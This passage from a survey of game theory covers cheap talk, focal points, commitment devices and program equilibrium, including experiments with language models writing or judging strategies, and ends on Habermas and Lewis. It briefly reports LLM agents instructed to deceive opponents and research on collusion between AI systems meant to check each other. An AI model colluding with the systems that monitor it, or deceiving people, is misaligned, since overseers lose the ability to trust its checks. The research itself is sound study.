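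Coordination is much easier if only one player speaks, as in a model that Farrell published in 1988. In the Scheduling Game, the speaker names its favourite slot, the listener's best reply is to go there, and the speaker gets 3. But if the players haven't settled who will speak, they have to bargain over that instead.

### What long negotiations guarantee

Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, found that if players talk for a long time and the whole negotiation is in equilibrium, each gets at least its payoff in the efficient Nash equilibrium it likes least, which is 1 in the Scheduling Game. Farrell and Rabin explain that, at worst, a player can give up and tell the other, "You choose." Rabin rejected the claims that talk always leads to a Nash equilibrium and that it always leads to an efficient one.

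Equilibrium here means that each player correctly anticipates how the other will negotiate. Rabin also dropped this assumption in a concept he called *negotiated rationalisability*. According to Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, players then maximise their expected payoffs given their beliefs, which must meet plausible restrictions but needn't match what the other player will do.

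A player who can always concede still expects at least 1 but may get less. Suppose each player thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will concede in the last round. Holding out then seems to be worth at least 2.7, while conceding earlier is worth 1, so both hold out. If each then goes to its favourite slot, both get 0. Programs with mistaken beliefs about each other clash in the same way, so DiGiovanni and colleagues had to rebuild Rabin's floor, as the Pareto meet minimum, on assumptions that don't require the players to predict each other's demands.

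Players can raise their minimum payoff by narrowing what they talk about. In *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication*, Rabin considers players who negotiate only over equilibria that stand out to them. If two players with a shared coin assumed that only equal divisions were open to discussion, they would settle on a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 and average 2 each. They would need to share this assumption before they started negotiating.

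*Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) instead requires an equilibrium to be communication-proof. This means that after the players have talked and learned what the talk reveals, talking again wouldn't let them move together to an equilibrium that is better for both. Sophisticated players would stop at such an equilibrium, assuming that they can recognise an improvement of this kind and move to it together.

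### Aumann's objection

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk can fail even when both players prefer the same equilibrium. In Farrell and Rabin's telling, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis and Calliope would both like to hunt stag together, but a hunter who goes after stag alone gets nothing. Artemis should hunt stag only if she thinks the chance that Calliope will too is above 7/8.

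Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. The statement is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But it isn't self-signalling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, which gets her 8 instead of 7. She would therefore say the same thing whatever she planned, and Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from the statement.

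One reply is that the argument assumes Artemis decides what to hunt before she speaks. If she decides afterwards and thinks Calliope believes her, her best choice is to hunt stag. This gives Calliope a reason to believe her, but only if Calliope thinks Artemis expects to be believed. Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate.

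Farrell and Rabin raise the same issue for two competing firms, one of which says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." A firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to cut output, because it earns more until the rival reacts. Competition law nevertheless discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence generally supports the law. They add that the invitation would become self-signalling if the punishment for cheating left the cheater sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never cooperated.

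Aumann's objection is weaker against talk about commitment devices. A hunter who breaks her word gains a point if the other hunter trusts her, but a player who promises to submit CliqueBot and then defects gains nothing from being trusted. That player has no reason to lie, though no reason to be honest either. Experiments suggest that this difference matters.

### What people do with messages

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had subjects play a battle of the sexes once with each partner. Some pairs couldn't communicate. In others, one player or both could say which action they planned to take, with either one or three rounds of messages when both could speak. Crawford's survey compares the results with those from Stag Hunt games:

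| | No messages | One player speaks | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes: players coordinate | 41% | 95% | 55% with one round, 63% with several |
| Stag Hunt: players reach the better equilibrium | Almost 0% | 53% | 90% |

When players' interests conflict, having only one of them speak helps them coordinate, and pairs with a single speaker almost always ended up at that speaker's favourite equilibrium. When both players speak, their announcements can cancel out. According to Crawford, the results are very close to predictions based on Farrell's models.

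Players in a Stag Hunt need reassurance more than a tie-breaker. A hunter who announces a plan to hunt stag still doesn't know what a silent partner will do, so it helps if both speak. But in *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues found that letting both players speak didn't always reduce coordination failures in games that also offered a cooperative strategy.

The success of talk in the Stag Hunt experiment need not contradict Aumann, because a player who chose the safe action got the same payoff whatever the partner did, and so had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton repeated the experiment and got similar results. They then changed the payoffs so that players choosing the safe action strictly preferred their partners to take the risk, as in Aumann's example. According to Crawford, subjects promised to play for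 the better equilibrium just as often as before, but their promises were far less credible.

Aumann was therefore right that a motive to mislead weakens a promise, although he may have exaggerated how much. The players who promise to submit CliqueBot are in a situation closer to the original experiment, in which talk worked well.

People are also more honest than the simplest theory predicts. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, studied a battle of the sexes in which each player had private information. Subjects told the truth about it roughly 80% of the time, and they earned more when only one player could speak. These subjects had a lifetime of ordinary conversation behind them, so their honesty doesn't show how agents without that background would behave.

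### What the words must already mean

All these models assume that the players understand each other's words, but they differ in when a listener believes them:

| Model | What the players say | When the listener believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell, 1987 | Both announce their own plans | When the two plans form an equilibrium |
| Farrell, 1988 | One player suggests what everyone should do | When following the suggestion is rational for everyone who believes it |
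| Rabin, 1994 | Both negotiate over many rounds | When they agree on an equilibrium |
| Aumann, 1990 | One player announces a plan | Only if the speaker would not say the same thing with a different plan |

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about meaning. Farrell and Rabin point out that there is always a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the speaker sends messages unrelated to the truth and the listener ignores them. Neither can gain by changing their behavior alone. Roberto could rationally treat "I'm off to Eatery 2" as noise, although Farrell and Rabin note that people who think this way tend to end up eating alone.

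Words can also have equilibrium meanings that differ from their ordinary ones. Suppose Sally is applying for a job and wants the employer to know how able she is. She could say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, as long as the employer understood the code. She could even say "my ability is low" to mean that it is high. The usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria compare payoffs. They can't distinguish between these codes because the choice of words doesn't directly affect payoffs.

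Farrell and Rabin therefore add the *rich-language assumption*. The players share a language in which they can express any relevant message, so a listener may disbelieve a statement but can't fail to understand it. The assumption eliminates some equilibria as well as selecting among codes. For example, suppose Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing but would earn more if the employer hired her as a manager before learning which one. In one equilibrium, she reveals the answer because the employer interprets everything she says as naming one task or the other. If she can say "I won't tell you" and the employer understands it, that is no longer an equilibrium.

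Players can sometimes create a language by trial and error. Andreas Blume and colleagues ran experiments with abstract symbols and scrambled the labels so that subjects couldn't rely on familiar meanings. Crawford reports that informative communication usually emerged anyway, though more slowly than with a common language. The results supported theories of how this happens more strongly when the players' interests were closely aligned. Two parties about to make a single irrevocable commitment have no time to learn a code this way.

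### Focal points

Players who can't talk may still converge on an option that stands out. In Schelling's best-known example, from 1960, two people have agreed to meet in New York but forgotten to say where. The most common answer at the time was Grand Central Station. The payoffs don't favour the station, but it works because each person expects the other to think of it.

Farrell and Rabin think talk works better than focal points. Focal points come from habits and surroundings, so they rarely suit the situation exactly. In their restaurant example, Susan and Roberto get 3 each if they meet at any restaurant in town except the one at the railway station, where they get 1 each. If the station is the obvious meeting place, they may end up there, even though a single sentence could have brought them to a better restaurant.

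A public suggestion can create a focal point, but people don't follow every suggestion. John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio tested this by recommending an equilibrium that subjects were free to ignore. Crawford gives the results:

| What the experimenters suggested | How often players coordinated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| One of three equally good, fair and efficient equilibria | 98% |
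| An inefficient equilibrium | 17–25% |
| An unfair equilibrium | 16% |

An outside suggestion therefore worked almost perfectly as a tie-breaker, but it worked worse than no suggestion when following it meant accepting an unfair or wasteful result. Players might also resist a published contract or default program that favoured one side.

Even a small difference in payoffs can weaken a focal point. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2008 that people coordinate well on an obvious label when both options pay the players equally, but much less well when each option pays a different player slightly more. Players then have other things to consider, such as whether to insist on their own favourite or defer to the other's, and the rate of matching falls quickly. Two people chosen at random will match 82% of the time if 90% of people choose the obvious option, but only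 52% of the time if 60% do.

Equal division is a focal point when players bargain freely. In experiments by Alvin Roth, talk tended to focus subjects on the one or two standards of fairness they had enough information to apply. With two standards, they may still have to bargain over which to use. Costa-Gomes, in *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication*, adapted Rabin's theory to analyse such experiments. Crawford reports that most of the results fit negotiated rationalisability if each subject insists on an efficient equilibrium that is fair by some available standard.

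### Acting on an agreement nobody made

The psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed a different explanation of silent coordination in 2014. In their theory of *virtual bargaining*, players ask what they would agree to do if they could negotiate, and then play their part in that agreement. If two players each get 2 when both choose "high", 1 when both choose "low" and nothing when their choices differ, they would agree on "high". Ordinary game theory counts both "high" and "low" as equilibria, but *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games* (Radzvilas, 2016) reports that over 90% of people choose "high".

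Misyak and Chater use the Nash solution as a starting point for predicting the imagined agreement. As Radzvilas objects, this requires a disagreement point, and a game with several equilibria has several candidates. In one of his examples, the row player chooses *a* or *b* and the column player chooses *e* or *f*:

| | Column plays *e* | Column plays *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays *a* | 6, 11 | 0, 0 |
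| Row plays *b* | 4, 4 | 8, 7 |

Suppose the players imagine different negotiations, with the row player taking (8, 7) as the fallback and the column player taking (6, 11). Each finds that no agreement would make both players better off than the fallback it assumed. The row player therefore plays *b*, the column player plays *e*, and they get 4 each, which is worse for both than either equilibrium.

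A common disagreement point might not be enough to select an agreement. In another of Radzvilas's games, the fallback gives each player 1, and three agreements give (17, 2), (2, 17) and (5, 5). The product of the gains is 16 in every case, so the Nash solution doesn't distinguish between them. Radzvilas suggests that players compare how many better options each would have to give up. Each player gives up one under (5, 5), while under either of the other agreements one player gives up two and the other none. This rule needs no disagreement point, but both players have to use it.

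Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans*, tested whether people can find such agreements over time. They recruited 125 people online and had pairs play 30 rounds without communicating. In each round, each player decided whether to press a button. On average, if exactly one pressed, that player got 7 points and the other got 3. If neither pressed, each got 1, and if both pressed, each got nothing.

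One player in each pair was red and the other blue. Before every round, they saw the roll of a die with two red, two blue and two yellow faces. They could silently agree to each press when the die showed their own colour. But they could just as well press when it showed the other player's colour, or ignore the die and take turns.

The researchers modelled players who watch their partner's choices to work out which agreement the partner is following. This model predicted 67% of decisions correctly, compared with 61.5% for a model in which players repeat actions that were rewarded. It was also the best fit for the most people by one statistical measure, 36 against 30. By a measure that penalises extra parameters more heavily, it was the best fit for only 24 people, while the simple learning model was the best fit for 30.

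This is modest evidence for virtual bargaining. It also concerns players who could recover from early mistakes, whereas players who submit binding programs may have to guess the agreement correctly the first time.

### From private information to proof

The messages discussed so far are mainly about the players' plans. Players may also need to know facts about each other, such as how much each values a deal or how likely each is to win a fight. Cheap talk conveys such facts only to the extent that the players' interests align.

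If Sally would enjoy a demanding job only with the ability to do it, the employer can believe what she says about her ability. If she wants the job regardless, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able. If her motive to exaggerate is weaker, she can be informative but vague, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982.

Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she always wants the employer to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. She can credibly say only whether it is below or above 0.3. The employer then estimates her ability at 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is 0.2, she would like the employer to think it is 0.3. The estimate of 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, so she tells the truth and says "below".

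Promised payments can make statements more credible. For example, a shop that would have to refund the price of a defective product has less reason to recommend one. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, Geffner (2026) studies games in which an informed adviser and a decision-maker can each promise such payments before they talk. If both commit at the same time, their total payoff can be lower than in every equilibrium of the game without payments. If the decision-maker commits first, there is always an equilibrium with the largest possible total payoff, but there may also be bad ones. The parties therefore still have to choose who commits and when.

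Proof would remove the need to trust the other side's statements. When people can prove what they know, staying silent often reveals it anyway. The strongest candidates prove their strength, the next strongest do so to avoid being mistaken for weaker ones, and so on down. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines a case in which this process fails.

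Two countries are close to war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Suppose a strong country 2 would win 60% of the time and a weak one 20%, and that fighting costs each side 10% of the territory's value. Country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that country 2 is strong. It does best on average by offering 10% of the territory, which a weak country 2 would accept but a strong one would reject, leading to war.

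A strong country 2 could say that it is strong, but a weak one would make the same claim. It could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 1 would then offer only 50%, which is what a strong country 2 can expect from war anyway, so country 2 would gain nothing from the proof.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player chooses a device that can read the other's device. If the devices match, they reveal their owners' private information to each other and carry out an agreed plan, which can include leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, each device withholds its owner's information and punishes the other player.

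They prove a folk theorem for these devices. Any feasible outcome is an equilibrium if each player expects, given what it knows, to get at least as much as it could while the others punished it. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covered only outcomes in which nobody would gain by lying about private information. Verified disclosure removes this restriction, so every efficient outcome that meets the other conditions is an equilibrium.

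The devices needn't be identical copies. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot to a program that accepts any program that discloses its information and carries out its part of the plan. Their program has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, which makes it slightly exploitable. If that chance is 1%, a player who deviates can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

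In practice, reading a program may also reveal the secrets it is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of AI agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't. They acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough for their scheme, and that separately developed systems may be unable to verify each other's devices.

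Even with perfect proof, the countries have to choose a division. If country 2 is strong, war would be worth 50% of the territory to it and 30% to country 1. Any division that gives country 2 between 50% and 70% would therefore be better for both than war, and the theorem supports all of them. The countries have to choose one before the facts are known, because the devices disclose information only as part of a common plan. If one country's device specifies 55% for a strong country 2 and the other's specifies 65%, neither accepts the other's plan, and country 2's strength stays secret.

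## Experiments with programs and language models that read each other

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. Entrants could submit any program, however obscure. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that attempts to analyse this code failed so badly that the top three finishers were programs that ignored it and played at random.

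Unlike CliqueBot, proof searches and simulations, random play doesn't depend on meeting a suitable opponent. But it gives the opponent no reason to cooperate, because it cooperates with the same probability whatever the opponent does. The result is therefore better evidence that code-reading programs failed to find partners than that random play is a good strategy. A second tournament, in 2014, gave entrants a built-in way to simulate their opponents safely, so they no longer had to arrive at a common method independently.

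### Language models that write programs

Language models can now do some of the code reading that the entrants of 2013 failed at. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for about 88% of the programs when the researchers hid the programs' names, and for about 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

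This is easier than reading an opponent in a program game, because the partner in the test reads nothing, so no program's behaviour depends on what another program predicts about it. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones probably read code better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents write programs to play against each other. Both agents ran on Kimi K2, an open-weight language model. Each pair played ten matches in a row, and the researchers repeated this ten times for each type of pair. A match was either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a game on a grid in which players gain by collecting coins and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Each program received the other's current code as input. Before writing its next program, each agent also saw the other's code from the previous match and the record of play. The agents had no separate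 channel for messages.

Each agent had one of three instructions: maximise its own payoff, do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or use deception where it helped. All three types generally did best against the second, cooperative type, but they exploited it only moderately. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that, but the agents still responded to each other. A second language model, GPT-4o, judged that only 9.9% of the programs in later matches were unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over the ten matches, and the agents settled on variants of Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

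These agents reached compatible strategies by adapting to each other from match to match, with help from their shared training. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the models' training data contain a great deal about Tit for Tat. Two copies of one model don't have to negotiate over a strategy that both already know. Because the later programs responded mainly to past moves, any cooperation between them looks more like ordinary repeated play than program equilibrium.

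Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which of the three instructions would spread in a large population. They used *replicator dynamics*, a model in which a type's share grows or shrinks depending on whether it earns more or less than the average. In the coin game, the payoff-maximising agents took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could form a stable population, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

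They describe the results as approximate program equilibria, but the calculation uses only the average payoffs of three instructions against each other, and nobody searched for a program that would do better.

A related method, from *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), consists entirely of players taking turns adapting to each other's programs. On each turn, a language model reads the opponent's program, writes the best reply it can, and revises this reply using the payoffs and the results of software tests. Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several standard coordination games and a cooperative task on a grid.

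If one program already plays a particular equilibrium of a coordination game, the other player's best reply is usually to play the same one. The first program's author can therefore choose the equilibrium for both players. This is harmless when they only need to match. In the Scheduling Game, though, a first program that always chose slot 1 would give its author a payoff of 3 and the other player 1, so the players would have to settle whose program comes first.

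### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaces programs with short documents in ordinary English. In each round, one player (the dictator) has 60 units and either keeps them all or splits them equally with the other player (the recipient). The dictator's document can make this choice depend on the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's document requires.

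Each extra unit is worth less to a player than the one before. In Glass's scale, 30 units are worth 3.43 points and 60 units are worth 4.11. Sharing therefore costs the dictator 0.68 points and gives the recipient 3.43, about five times as much. Nine strategies played every strategy, including themselves, in both roles. The table gives six of them:

| Strategy | When it shares | Total points |
|---|---|---|
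| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative, but not unconditionally so | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the recipient follows a norm of reciprocal cooperation | 56.30 |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule is consistent with both sharing and both taking, and nothing in the document settles which. The same is true of two people who will each go on vacation only if the other does, since both could go or both could stay home. The model that acted as judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than to the strategy. The judge thus made a choice that the people who wrote two such documents would otherwise have had to make. The tournament's rules also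 forbid secret handshakes, which excludes strategies such as CliqueBot that cooperate only with a text they recognise.

Glass checked the judge by giving the same 81 decisions to two other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78, although a fallback model had to decide eight of Fable's cases. Sol and Fable disagreed with each other on five. All the disagreements were about how one strategy should classify another, such as whether a document counts as too generous.

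This agreement rate is high, but a single judge interprets both documents in the tournament. If each party brought its own model, a small difference in interpretation could change the outcome from both parties sharing to one taking from the other. The parties would therefore have to agree on an interpreter, much as programs that search for proofs need compatible proof systems.

#### Two norms that punish each other

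Cooperation coalition takes from unconditionally generous players because such players reward exploiters. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from a generous player. Each therefore takes from the other, although both are meant to reward cooperation and punish exploitation. Over their two rounds together, each gets 4.11 points instead of the 6.87 it would get if both shared.

Glass tested which norm would win using a population model in which strategies that earn more become more common. When payoffs strongly affect which strategies people adopt, two mixes are stable. In one, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each make up a third of the population, and Generous almost disappears. In the other, Mirror makes up 30%, Chivalry 19%, and Generous and two other cooperative strategies about 17% each.

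Of 2,000 random starting populations, 79.6% ended at the first mix and 20.4% at the second. The initial shares of the two rival norms alone predicted the result 91% of the time. If Cooperation coalition starts with 10% of the population, for example, Chivalry must start with roughly 23% to prevail. Followers of the two norms punish each other even though the two mixes differ in total welfare by only 0.3%.

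Only the first mix is stable when there are fewer than about 26 units to divide. The same is true if around 11% of the people who write the strategies care only about total welfare while the rest care only about their own payoff.

Glass's model also excludes the tournament's worst Nash equilibrium, in which everybody always takes. The model always leaves every strategy with at least a tiny share, and in a mixed population Selfish earns less than Cooperation coalition. The starting mix determines which of the other two equilibria the population reaches. The strategies never discuss or revise their norms.

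### Programs that spread through a population

Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to study equilibrium selection among programs. Their main library contains eight programs: an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, DupocBot, CupodBot, and four that simulate how the opponent would treat certain other programs. One of these, TitForTatBot, does whatever the opponent would do to an unconditional cooperator. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator loses 1.

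If both players choose from this library, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate. The second contains a single equilibrium, in which both cooperate about 61% of the time. In the third, neither player ever cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixes, and every one reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all of them. In 955, it shared the population with the unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot. These three programs always cooperate with each other, so they earn the same once the other programs have died out, and the starting mix affects how many of each remain.

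DupocBot protects the population against exploiters. An unconditional defector earns 3 against an unconditional cooperator, so it can invade a population of cooperators. Against a population of DupocBots, the defector earns 0, while the DupocBots earn 2 from each other.

The result is less certain with other libraries. When Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one program, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. One troll cooperates even with the unconditional defector but defects against DupocBot, which gives defectors an advantage while DupocBot is rare. Adding two more programs that search for proofs, including CIMCIC, brought the share back to 100%.

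The outcomes of two pairings in the main library also depend on the unsolved question about proof lengths. The 100% figure is for the case where DupocBot's searches fail in those pairings. If they succeed, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation.

Randomly drawn starting mixes also tend to be varied. With eight programs and all mixes equally likely, the chance that unconditional defectors begin with more than 90% of the population is one in ten million. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how cooperation would begin in a population made up almost entirely of defectors. DupocBot could still spread there, because it does as well as a defector against defectors and better against its own copies, but only very slowly at first.

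#### Partial transparency

In a second set of experiments, each program receives a probability for every program the opponent might be, instead of reading the opponent's code. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues varied the quality of the information and the required total probability, which measures the program's caution.

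They measured transparency as the percentage of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. At 0%, the programs learn nothing, and at 100% they know exactly which program they face. One kind of information makes programs hard to tell apart if they behave alike, and the other if their code is similar. The table shows how much transparency full cooperation needed:

| Probability a program requires before it cooperates | Transparency needed: information about behaviour | Transparency needed: information about code |
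|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 20% |
| 70% | 44% | 37% |
| 80% | 48% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. When programs require a probability of 80% and the information concerns behaviour, every equilibrium at 47% transparency results in mutual defection. At 48%, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but a fully cooperative one also appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they keep cycling and both players cooperate about a fifth of the time.

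These clean thresholds depend on the same assumption about proof lengths. If DupocBot's searches succeed in the disputed pairings, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but cautious programs can also cooperate in some separate ranges of low transparency.

A theorem in the paper shows that if each player can always make its program act differently without changing what the other side observes, the outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are the same as in the base game. This is because no program can then reward or punish what the other player really does. Information about an opponent therefore supports cooperation only if it would reveal a switch to defection.

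Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, so they regard cooperation here as a danger and transparency as something a designer might want to limit. The important restriction for equilibrium selection is that all the programs in the library use the same definition of cooperation, and none requires a lopsided contract. The simulations show mixed populations settling on mutual cooperation, the only pair of actions that both sides prefer to mutual defection. They don't show what would happen if some programs cooperated only under a contract that gave their authors 3.5 and others only under the reverse contract.

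### Agents that learn to commit

The agents that Zhu and colleagues trained come closer to negotiating, since each sees the other's proposed action before deciding whether to bind itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect whenever the agreement failed. Agents trained with an ordinary learning method and no commitments ended in mutual defection, as did agents that could offer each other side payments.

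Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even with the commitment stage. Zhu and colleagues worried that agents might never find the better equilibrium, so they added a training term to push agents towards agreements that benefit everyone. It penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than having no agreement. Agents can still reject proposals that don't suit them, but the penalty makes each agent consider the others' payoffs when it makes a proposal. A purely selfish agent would do so only as far as it helped to win the others' consent.

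With this penalty, the method also worked in groups. In a game where each player is tempted to let the others contribute to a public good, groups of two to ten agents agreed to their joint proposals more than 99% of the time. In another version, agents had to estimate how the others made decisions instead of seeing this directly. They still learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though their behaviour fluctuated more while they learned.

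The format removed some of the problems from earlier sections. A proposal is an action from a list that both agents share, and it takes effect only if both commit, so the agents can't misread each other's wording or submit contracts in different languages. The agents also learned by playing with each other many times. Two agents from separate training runs might have learned to expect different proposals, as happened to the agents with conflicting standards of fairness that Stastny and colleagues paired.

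### Focal points and unequal splits

In these experiments, language models never choose between options that differ only in their labels, as in Schelling's question about where to meet in New York. The nearest evidence comes from Glass's judges. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI all read Mirror's ambiguous rule as a reason for two copies to share. They might have learned a common default from similar human writing. But sharing is also better for both players, so the models could have chosen it from the payoffs alone.

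A cleaner test would use options with equal payoffs, shuffle the order in which each model sees them, and include models from different developers. Two copies of Kimi K2 might choose the same meeting place because they are the same model, so their agreement wouldn't show whether either could coordinate with a different model.

The experiments with language models don't address unequal splits either. The agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study could in principle have found lopsided arrangements over ten rounds, but the researchers measured average payoffs and features of the programs, not how agents chose between rival divisions. In Glass's game, a dictator can only share equally or take everything, so nobody can propose a 60/40 split.

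Zhu and colleagues did include a game in which the division of gains matters. Two agents repeatedly choose whether to take or yield. If one takes while the other yields, the taker gains 2 points and the other loses 1. Otherwise both get 0. A commitment for one step can't benefit both, so the agents could commit to several steps at once. They learned to alternate, which gives each 1 point for every two steps.

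Alternating is an obvious solution, but the agents must still agree on who takes first. If a point is worth 10% less at each later step, the agent that takes first gets 1.1 points from the first two steps and the other gets 0.8. The length of the commitment can matter more. Over two steps, the only joint plans that benefit both agents are the two ways of alternating. Over five steps, one agent could take three times and the other twice, for totals of 4 and 1 before any discount. Both would do better than without an agreement, but each would prefer to be the one that gets 4. If each insisted on taking three times, they would reject each other's plans and get nothing.

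## Whether the negotiation presupposes sincerity and mutual recognition

Parties who can't match by habit or shared training have to talk before they commit. Some philosophers think that talking already requires trust of the kind that people build commitment devices to do without. Applied to these devices, their view suggests the following argument:

1. Commitment devices don't select their own equilibrium.
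2. To select one, the parties have to communicate.
3. Communication presupposes that the parties are sincere and recognise each other as partners.
4. Verification therefore can't replace sincerity and recognition, because the parties must rely on both before they have a device to verify.

The commitment folk theorem supports the claim that commitment devices don't select an equilibrium, since the same devices sustain every acceptable outcome. Devices select one only when somebody has limited the choice of devices in advance. In the divorce example, hiring a flexible lawyer is never a mistake, but only because the spouses can't hire a lawyer who holds out for 3.5.

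The claim that selection requires communication is too strong. Two copies of one program match without communicating, and two programmers who have never met can submit DupocBot and the ε-grounded FairBot and still get 3 points each. But a common source or a tolerant design doesn't help parties who want different splits and have no shared history. These parties do seem to need to talk, so for them the argument depends on what talking presupposes.

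### Habermas on what speakers claim

Habermas (1929–2026) distinguished two ways of using language to coordinate. In *strategic action*, each party tries to get its own way by influencing the other, for example with an offer or a threat. The other party cooperates because of what it expects to gain or avoid. In *communicative action*, the parties cooperate because both accept that there are good reasons for what they are doing.

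A speaker engaged in communicative action makes three *validity claims*, and the listener can challenge any of them. Suppose player 1 sends player 2 a file and says, "Let's both submit this." Player 1 claims that certain things are true, such as that the file is a working copy of CliqueBot. It also claims that the proposal is right under norms both players accept, and that it is sincere, meaning that it intends to submit the file. By speaking, player 1 commits to supporting these claims with reasons if player 2 asks.

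Habermas thought that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones, but not the reverse. A player who lies about which file it will submit succeeds only if the other player thinks it is sincere. If Habermas is right, purely strategic players couldn't build a practice of negotiating from nothing.

Most commentators think Habermas failed to prove this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. One reason is that he defined the ordinary use of language in terms of reaching agreement, so his argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. Uwe Steinhoff argues that the dependence runs the other way. The number of claims is also open to dispute. Andreas Dorschel points out that a listener can reject a remark for its volume or style, which none of the three claims covers. In *What is a Validity Claim?* (1998), Joseph Heath notes that Habermas never defined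 "validity claim" precisely, and said only that truth is one and that rightness and sincerity are analogous to it.

The example of the liar is also not enough to support the argument. A liar depends on the listener's *expectation* of sincerity, and lying would stop working if everybody lied all the time. Communication therefore requires enough honesty to make believing people worthwhile, but that doesn't mean either party to a particular negotiation must be honest.

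Understanding a proposal also differs from accepting it. If player 1 says, "I'll sign only if I get 3.5", player 2 can understand this and still think it outrageous. Habermas later distinguished a strong form of communicative action, in which the parties share norms that give them reasons to act, from a weak form, in which they rely on each other only for information about the world. Players who are choosing a file may need only the weak form. Player 2 needs to know what player 1 will submit, but the two players don't have to agree about what makes a division fair.

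Habermas didn't expect people to reach a deep consensus every time they trade. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that markets and bureaucracies relax the demands of communicative action within legal limits, and that participants understand that everyone is pursuing their own success. A negotiation over commitment devices resembles a market in this respect. But Habermas thought markets work only within a society whose members already engage in full communicative action, and two separately built AI agents may have no such society around them.

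### Lewis and Skyrms on meaning without prior norms

The philosopher David Lewis offered a different account in *Convention* (1969), in which meaning arises from the players' interests. His example is Paul Revere, who in 1775 needed to know whether British troops were coming by land or by sea. A sexton watched the troops and hung one lantern in a church tower for land or two for sea. Both men wanted Revere to give the right warning.

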